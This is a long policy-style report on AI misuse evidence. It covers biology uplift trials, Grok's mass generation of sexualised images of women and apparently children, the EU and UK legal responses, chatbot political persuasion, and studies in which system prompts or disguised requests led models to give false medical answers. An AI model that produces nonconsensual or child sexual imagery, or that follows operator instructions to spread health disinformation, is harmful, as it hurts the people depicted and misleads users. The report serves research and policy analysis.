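Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people overrate this obstacle. They wrote it with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff also worked on the computer study. They separate routine technique from expert judgement, and estimate that a novice can learn pipetting and sterile work in days with supervision or weeks without, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The cell culture result supports their claim about routine technique. With no AI and no teacher, 55 per cent of novices completed the cell culture task, far more than the researchers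 had expected for a skill that people usually learn from a mentor.

A later reanalysis suggests that some failures that looked like poor laboratory technique began with bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports what SecureBio and RAND researchers found in the AI group's transcripts and notebooks from the DNA task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the correct pieces, but many of them had also ordered wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of these succeeded.

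That raises the success rate at the laboratory bench from 12 in 56 (21 per cent) to as much as 12 in 29 (41 per cent). The 29 may have been more careful in general, so the others would not necessarily have done as well with better advice. Even among the 29, more than half failed. Physical skill was an obstacle in the DNA task, but a smaller one than the original count implied.

**Outcome measures** also explain much of the gap. The computer study gave credit for each correct answer, and a mistake on one question didn't affect the next. The laboratory trial's main measure required success at three difficult tasks, in which one contaminated dish or wrong piece of DNA could undo days of work. When Hong and colleagues counted steps instead of finished products, their results moved closer to the computer study's.

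The models are a poor explanation for the difference between the two studies' results because they overlapped heavily. AI users in both studies had OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Safeguards can't explain the difference either. The laboratory models ran without safety classifiers, while some models in the computer study refused requests, which should have made the laboratory effect larger.

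Time probably mattered less than it might seem. Laboratory participants had up to 156 hours, long enough for someone with only a search engine to catch up. But in the computer study, the scores of people without AI stayed mostly flat when they had more time, while those of the AI group rose on most tasks.

**Elicitation**, the effort to draw out a model's full ability, was weak in both studies. Everyone in the laboratory trial received four hours of training in using AI, but 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph could have helped a model spot a problem. On most of the computer tests with data, the best model working alone outscored the novices who were using AI. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people relied on the models too little. Poor elicitation suggests that both studies understate what a skilled user could get from the models, but it doesn't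 explain why one effect was so much larger than the other. Using the models more isn't a simple fix either, since laboratory participants who did so were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

Mid-2025 models most likely helped novices a great deal in finding and working out answers, but gave them some wrong ones and left them to do the physical work themselves. The two results are compatible, because novices can answer biology questions better and still show only a small or undetectable gain in finished laboratory work. The laboratory trial also can't rule out a gain, because it would probably miss a doubling.

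### What is known about newer models

Neither study describes the models of late 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the DNA task, and that they handle badly written requests better. This is a reason to expect more uplift if the trial were repeated, but that uplift hasn't been measured because no novice used the improved answers in a laboratory.

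In April 2026 Anthropic reported two newer trials of Claude Mythos Preview. In one, trained biologists rather than novices wrote virology protocols. The other concerned catastrophic scenarios. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the model report, protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. No one produced a complete protocol. In the scenario trial, the graders judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

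Mythos Preview's lower failure count suggests progress, but the newer of the two Opus models did worse than the older one, which is a reason to interpret the count cautiously. Either the newer Opus model was less useful for this task, or differences between the participants were large enough to hide the improvement.

The same notes report that Mythos Preview, working alone, scored 0.574 on the test of practical virology problems. The novices in the computer study averaged 0.277 with the help of 2025 models. Scores like this are part of the reason developers have become more cautious. MCNAIR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that the company already treats several of its models as past its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, the one that concerns people with basic technical training. The review urges Anthropic to run more tests with human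 participants.

A larger laboratory effect would not mean an equally large increase in danger. In a survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a forecast, but it makes sense that the risk would increase less than the uplift. The trial supplied a laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and it tested people who had no wish to harm anyone.

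### Why such trials are hard to repeat

The first problem is that new models come out faster than a trial can be completed and published. In reflections published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors counted four leading models launched while the trial was running. Participants gained access to two new releases partway through, so the label "mid-2025 models" covers a changing mixture. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, companies had already moved on to newer models. Another team could follow the same protocol with current models, but a different result might reflect the models, participants' greater experience with AI, or chance.

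Keeping a comparison group away from AI is also getting harder. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network, but four of the 76 people assigned to work without AI reported occasionally using such tools to help them study. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues told participants how to avoid AI summaries in search results, but couldn't rule out that some used a chatbot elsewhere.

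Some people now refuse to be in a comparison group. METR ran trials of how much AI speeds up programmers, and Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes it as saying that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Lower pay also discouraged people. METR (2026) thinks it is probably missing data on the most active users, who may be the ones who benefit most.

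One way around this problem is to give every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a November pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a piece of software run faster. The Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A biology trial could use the same design, and volunteers would have less reason to refuse. But it would measure what a new model adds to an old one, not the total uplift compared with using the internet alone.

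Researchers cannot keep participants from knowing whether they have a chatbot. In a drug trial, the comparison group takes a placebo, so hope and disappointment affect both groups alike. Here, AI users may try harder because they expect to do well, or give up sooner when the help disappoints them. During the laboratory trial, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues scored samples blind, which removes bias from the judging but not from the participants' effort.

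The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR's author nevertheless considers skilled staff scarcer than money, and points out that a well-known set of biology test questions cost an estimated $2.9 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing an extra model adds little once the participants are in place. The author proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quicker automated tests for the models released in between. That works only if a company can tighten safeguards after a worrying result, which it can't do for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

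Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check, because the most realistic tasks are the least safe to publish. Active Site avoided much of this problem by using harmless materials, and an advisory board reviewed the risks before publication. The team released its statistical plan and analysis code, so others can check how it reached its conclusions. Parts of the computer study are harder to repeat because some of its questions are not public. Anthropic's weapon-planning trials are even harder to repeat because publishing the best plans would be dangerous.

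### Guidelines, and an argument against significance tests

The 2026 guidelines mentioned above contain 33 rules under five principles, borrowed mostly from medicine, psychology and economics. Four of the principles concern whether a trial supports its conclusion. The trial should measure the ability it claims to measure, show that AI caused the difference, state which people and settings the result applies to, and have enough data. The fifth principle is openness, so that others can check and repeat the work. Separate standards exist for reporting automated tests.

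For trials of chatbots, this means fixing the model version where possible, watching for AI use in the comparison group, recording prompts and settings, and deciding on the analysis before seeing the results. The laboratory trial shows why the last rule matters. After the study had ended, the team lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, because the original target was unrealistic for the materials it had supplied. The change would have been suspicious if the researchers had known which group it favoured, but they made it before finding out.

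The most demanding rule concerns statistical significance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the limit at 0.5 per cent, instead of the usual 5, for a new claim that AI caused something. The computer study's main result would pass easily. But a laboratory trial to detect a doubling from 6.6 per cent would need about 500 people per group, nearly twice as many as under the usual limit. So a rule meant to prevent false alarms could leave regulators with fewer trials, or more trials that miss real dangers.

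Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reject the whole approach for studies like these. They asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, who had no laboratory experience, to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without.

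With groups of five, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least as large as this threefold difference about 26 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that people vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for formal significance tests to make sense. They prefer a detailed record of what each person did at each step and how the AI helped or misled them. In their preliminary sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none, a problem that a risk ratio would not have revealed.

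They are right about what small studies are good for. Their argument is less convincing as a rule for all uplift studies, because a detailed account of ten people can't measure whether AI makes success more likely. The laboratory trial shows that one study can provide both that measurement and a detailed account. Rodriguez and colleagues could trace failures in the DNA task to the wrong materials because Active Site had kept the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts as well as their scores.

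## Sexual images of real people and of children

Sexual images of children, or of adults who never agreed to them, are harmful in themselves, so researchers don't need uplift trials like those in biology. They can count the images, although the law prevents most researchers from handling the worst ones.

### How image models made this abuse cheap

Faked nude photographs are older than generative AI, but making a convincing one used to take skill with editing software. An image-editing model needs only a photograph and a written instruction. It keeps the parts of the photograph that the instruction doesn't change, such as the face and the background, and generates the rest, so the person is still recognisable even though the body is invented.

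An abuser who wants many images of one person can download an open-weight model and train it a little further on photographs of that person, until it can depict them in new scenes. Other people can then copy the adapted model and run it on their own computers.

Many abusers need neither method, because they can upload a picture to a "nudification" app or website and get back a nude version. The leading sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, over six million of them from the EU, according to research described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Visits measure demand rather than the number of images made, since one visit may produce several images or none.

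### Grok on X in the winter of 2025–26

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X at the time. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph and post the result publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that in late December 2025 users began asking Grok to undress women and children and pose them sexually. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from then, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

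Several groups estimated how many of these images were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, made the widest estimate. Bouchaud (2026) made another for the research group AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*.

| Estimate by | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
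| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, over 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |
| CCDH | The same sample | Sexualised images that probably showed children | 0.5%, or about 23,000 |
| Bouchaud | About 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI to help classify its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images in CCDH's sample were sexualised. CCDH estimated totals by multiplying each percentage from the sample by the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period.

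The estimate for children rests on 101 images in the sample. Even if CCDH classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age could put it outside that range. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), AI Forensics found that 2 per cent of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times CCDH's share. But that figure includes 18-year-olds and pictures that were not sexual, and Google's Gemini model judged the ages.

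Definitions matter more than sampling. CCDH classed an image as sexualised if it showed someone in underwear or swimwear, whether or not the person was real or had consented. This is broader than the legal definition of child abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, nevertheless treats an estimate of sexualised images as a minimum count of illegal ones, writing that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

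The broad finding holds despite these objections, because independent teams using different samples and definitions found that sexualised pictures made up a large share of what Grok posted. Early observers had seen far fewer. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a detection company's "conservative" estimate of about one nonconsensual image a minute on 31 December, in the part of the stream the company watched. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts CCDH's estimate to about 190 sexualised images a minute.

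*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), published on 3 January, quoted a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its maker knows or intends. In its own statement, which TechSpot quotes, X put the responsibility on users and warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

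On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell greatly. About a week later it said the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still drew women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual content in private, so nobody could count it as they had the public posts. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to have them removed, had already reported that people used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

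Authorities in several countries began investigations. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened one into X in January, and Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By October Ofcom was deciding whether X had met its legal duties. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom had found some users could still see pornography on X without verifying their age. After X fixed this, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints.

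The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle notes that X did not assess Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it has published. In one report, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The case was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle's article appeared.

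### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40 per cent rise compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high as in 2025. Some of the 2026 images showed children under two. Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images for which IWF recorded age and sex.

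The figures cover only still images that IWF analysed and judged to meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). They are a minimum, because they exclude video, which IWF says is also increasing, and anything its analysts never saw, such as images on private computers. They are also only a rough guide to the trend, because a rise could partly reflect more searching or more reports from the public.

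IWF's count can't be compared with CCDH's estimate of 23,000, because IWF checked every image against the law, while CCDH extrapolated from 101 images that met a looser definition. The two figures are therefore not evidence that Grok made several times as many illegal images in 11 days as everyone else made in six months.

Report Remove, a British service that lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down, had already received 420 reports in 2026 of images that the children believed someone had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These figures depend on the child noticing the image, daring to report it and being right that it is fake. They still matter because they come from identifiable victims, whereas some of the images IWF finds may show children who don't exist.

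### Why outsiders can't run the obvious test

A tester can find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about pathogens by asking it and reading the answer. Testing a model for child abuse images in the same way could be a crime, because a successful request creates an image that is illegal to make in the UK and many other countries, even if no real child was involved. Good intentions are not a reliable defence, so a careful outsider can't check a developer's claim that its model never produces this material, or repeat a test the developer says it ran.

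Testing for sexual images of adults is easier, because adult volunteers can consent to the use of their photographs. The News International cites a Reuters report that Grok was still making sexualised images of people when users said outright that the subjects had not consented. Other teams can check a finding like this with their own volunteers, without breaking the law.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the IWF, to test whether models can produce child abuse images. Testers would have legal protection as long as they kept to set conditions. The government also wanted the scheme to cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

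The same bill created an offence for models made to produce child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. InternetUA described the ban on such models as law by October 2026. Until ministers set the conditions for the testing scheme and authorise particular testers, an outside laboratory has no more protection than before. Even a working scheme would only partly restore reproducibility. A second authorised body could repeat a test, but an unauthorised university group could not, and nobody could publish the images as evidence.

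Testers can also use indirect methods that never generate an abusive image:

- **Testing abilities separately.** A tester can check whether a model draws sexual images of adults and whether it draws ordinary pictures of children. A model that does both may be able to combine them, so it needs stronger safeguards.
- **Testing the filter alone.** A developer can run written requests through the filter with the image generator switched off and count how many it misses. This doesn't show what the generator would draw from a request that looks innocent.
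- **Checking the training data.** Digital fingerprints of known abuse images allow researchers to search a dataset without viewing its contents. In 2023 researchers at Stanford used this method on LAION-5B, a public collection that developers had used to train image generators, and identified more than a thousand confirmed abuse images.
- **Using a harmless stand-in.** Researchers can remove a harmless subject from the training data and see how easily users can get the model to draw it anyway. This tests the filtering method, though the result may not carry over to abuse.

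Each of these is a reason for more or less concern, but none measures how often a finished product would produce the prohibited image. CCDH avoided the problem by sampling what Grok had already posted. That works only after the harm has happened, and only on a platform where the output is public and researchers can collect it. Oliver Marsh of the research group AlgorithmWatch complains that X blocked the group's work on sexual images. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes such images as a problem that goes well beyond Grok.

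### The EU ban

On 2 December 2026, the EU began applying a ban on AI systems that make such images. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The package also postponed other parts of the act, so the vote doesn't show how many members opposed the ban itself.

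The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. It does not cover cartoonish pictures of adults, or edits that do not change the degree of exposure, such as a change of background.

The ban also excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed adults if no intimate parts are visible and there is no explicit activity. Many of Grok's bikini pictures would therefore be lawful under it, even though the episode helped create the demand for the ban. Drawing the line at intimate parts gave lawmakers a clearer boundary, but women whose photographs Grok altered to show them in bikinis may have to rely on other laws.

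The rules differ for providers, which offer AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The wording in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the published law, prohibits a provider from offering a system whose purpose is to make this material. A provider of a general image generator also breaks the ban if both of these are true:

- such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification; and
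- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A deployer breaks the ban only by deliberately using a system to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses a tool to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph is therefore subject to criminal law rather than the ban, but the company that offered the tool may have broken the ban.

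Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows that the act applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Fines go up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out that for small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000.

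The European Parliament and Council list safeguards such as cleaning training data, training models to refuse requests, filtering requests and outputs, limiting use, and providing ways to detect and report abuse. They consider safeguards adequate if these match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such material. Safeguards must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. Systems meant for lawful sexual images need a reliable way to collect proof of the depicted person's consent.

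The law gives no figure for "sufficiently". A provider whose filter stops 99% of requests could claim to meet the standard, while a regulator might reply that each request it misses still does serious harm, and that it would miss 10,000 in a million. The words "reproducible" and "demonstrably" also imply repeated tests, which few people can lawfully run for child abuse images. The EU law allows such testing where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which covers people who had lawful authority to do what would otherwise be a crime. A laboratory may therefore be able to check compliance in some countries but not in others.

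### Removal under the US Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish or threaten to publish intimate images of a real person without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

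A removal law applies to images from any source, including open-weight models, and nobody has to prove which system made an image or test that system. But the victim has to find the image first, and the 48-hour deadline gives many people time to save it. The act does not cover images that stay private. The EU ban could prevent an image from being made, but only if a regulator can enforce it against the provider. Free-speech groups worry that platforms will remove lawful material after false complaints, because checking a request takes time and deleting the image is safer for the company.

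### Disputes over enforcement and open-weight models

On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research described by NewsIreland.EU. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be down. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, compared the ban to a speed limit without speed cameras.

The first-day count shows that most of these operators did not comply on their own despite months of notice, but it can't show that enforcement has failed. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such tools from spreading. Pressure on these companies may work better than fining small operators, because an anonymous website can ignore a fine but will struggle to find customers if app stores and social networks stop carrying it. National authorities can also pull unsafe AI products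 from the EU market (Euronews, 2026).

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only the will to enforce the Digital Services Act. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that lawmakers rushed the ban through the wrong process when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. EDRi also objects that companies can still export systems the EU prohibits.

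The reply to Vergnolle is that the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess these risks, but not the small firms that make nudification tools. Euronews reports that no single EU law specifically prohibited these practices before. That justifies a new rule for the small sites, but the argument is weaker for Grok, because the Commission already had powers over X and has been investigating for most of a year. Lawmakers defended the process by citing an "urgent need" for an explicit prohibition, but in doing so they did not address the complaint about exports.

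Open-weight models are harder to deal with because neither regulators nor the provider control the copies people have downloaded. The EU law makes some allowance for this. It requires corrections to be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. Critics can fairly say that this requires the least from providers of the models that are easiest to abuse.

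The ban still applies to anyone who adapts such a model to make nude images and offers the result on the EU market, because they are providing a system built for a prohibited purpose, whatever the original developer did. The original developer's position is less certain. If the downloaded model produces the material without further training, the developer needs adequate safeguards, and careful filtering of the training data is one of the few that still work after a download. If users first have to train the model further, that may count as a "significant technical modification", which the law doesn't define.

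For child abuse images, the UK ban also prohibits adapting a model to make them or passing such a model on. Police can use the ban against a person who never sold anything or ran a website. They still have to find that person, and platforms and AI developers have little to report about someone who works alone on a home computer and shares nothing.

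## False content in politics, health, finance and research

Most fabricated content, unlike sexual deepfakes, does harm only if somebody believes it. A deceiver has to make something plausible, tailor it to the target, get it in front of them and overcome their doubts. Generative AI helps much more with some of these steps than with others.

### Which steps AI makes cheaper

Generative AI saves the most effort in making the content. A convincing letter in a foreign language used to require a fluent writer, and a convincing imitation of a voice required a gifted mimic. A model now produces either in seconds. Tailoring the content to a target also takes little effort now, because a model can read thousands of public profiles and write a different message for each person.

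Spreading false content still requires accounts, phone numbers, an advertising budget or a publisher. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles. They still depended on real news outlets for readers and credibility, and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized ones around the world.

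Researchers studying effects on belief have focused most on conversation, because a chatbot or a person using a cloned voice can respond to each doubt as it comes up. A forged document can't answer questions, and a suspicious reader may put it aside.

### How far a chatbot can shift political opinions

Two papers published in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*, measured political persuasion by language models on a large scale. In the *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. In each text chat, one of 19 language models argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings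 with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

In the average condition, the chat moved opinion by 9.4 points. Many people will have moved a little without crossing the middle of the scale, so this figure is not the percentage who changed sides. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

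Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. Giving them information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average, although many people had feared that models would persuade by exploiting personal details.

Post-training also mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the gain the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also had a second model score at least 12 possible replies from a small open-weight model at each turn and send the most promising one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A campaign with little money could do the same, and no AI company could stop it.

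The most persuasive settings were also less accurate. Fact-checking software, which the team validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the models' 466,769 claims as accurate. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent when it was instructed to use facts. The team estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

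The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The number of checkable claims, true or false, predicted how persuasive a model was. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who co-wrote both papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model pushed to keep making factual claims eventually runs out of accurate ones.

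In the *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles to chat with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a real election. In the United States, before the 2024 presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. The effects were probably smaller in the United States because voters there had firmer views of two such familiar candidates.

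In all three countries, models supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai (2025) also stress this finding in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both papers. The finding is troubling because the models had instructions to be truthful, so a campaign could spread falsehoods through a chatbot without asking for any.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with skilled people, which the December papers did not do. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also tested ordinary people and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

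| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | About 12.9 |

The debaters then had two four-hour coaching sessions in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 51 words at human typing speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. In the original contest the AI's replies had averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. So the AI's advantage came largely from the length and speed of its replies, both of which would be more limited in a phone call or a doorstep conversation.

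In another of the team's experiments, AI raised more than three times as much real money for a charity as professional canvassers did, so its influence extends beyond survey answers.

All of these experiments used willing participants, and Nature Asia notes that those in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them. It is unclear how many voters would sit through a long political argument with a chatbot unpaid, or how much of the effect would remain after the other side replied.

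### What happened in the 2026 US elections

American campaigns used AI mainly to make advertisements. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, and groups affiliated with the Republican Party ran 90 per cent of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The multiple is so large mainly because campaigns spent so little in the 2024 cycle, at most about $62,000.

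Researchers could count only the AI ads they recognised. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) lists at least 164 ads by early September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. The true share may be higher, because undisclosed videos are easier to miss than labelled ones.

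In one set of ads from the Texas Senate race, a lifelike imitation of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, calls Jesus a "radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past. PolitiFact found that a group called Citizens for Sanity had posted, within several days, six AI-generated videos mocking Talarico. Some viewers will have taken them as satire and others as real footage. Spending figures don't show how viewers understood the ads or how many votes the ads changed.

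Few voters had the kind of conversation that worked in the experiments. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Records of chatbot use suggest that people mostly asked factual questions, such as when to vote, and much less often asked whom to vote for. The paper also describes an audit in which chatbots were right about voting procedures and eligibility roughly 92 to 95 per cent of the time, though they did worse in Spanish. A wrong answer can keep someone from voting, but it is an error rather than misuse.

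### Chatbots instructed to give false medical answers

Many companies build their own chatbots on top of a developer's model. They write a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to every conversation and that users don't normally see. A malicious operator can use the system prompt to make a health chatbot give false answers. The user has no harmful intent and may be the victim.

In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025), Modi, Menz and colleagues instructed five models to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, scientific tone, then asked each model ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 contained disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so eight times. The false answers included claims that vaccines cause autism,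 that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics.

Claude resisted such instructions more often than the other models did, which shows that better resistance is possible, but eight false answers in 20 would still make it dangerous as a health adviser. Asking each question twice gave some indication of consistency, but ten questions cover very little of medicine.

In November 2025, the same group tested six consumer chatbots with 90 prompts on six topics (Modi, Alex and colleagues, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*). Some prompts disguised the request, for instance as a story. ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation, but Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini often did when the request was disguised.

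The first test put the harmful instructions in the system prompt, using the access that software developers have. The second used the finished consumer products, where the tester could only type as an ordinary user. It extends the first study but doesn't replicate it, so the results don't show that OpenAI cut its failure rate from 100 per cent to zero. Even if a chatbot passed 90 independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent.

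Both studies measured what the models would write, but the harm depends on whether patients believe the answers or change their treatment, which neither study tested.

### Impersonation fraud

Voice-cloning software builds a numerical description of someone's voice from a recording, often a short one, and generates new speech to match. Video software can animate a photograph of a face or place it over an actor's face. Public figures and senior managers are easy to copy because their interviews and presentations are already online.

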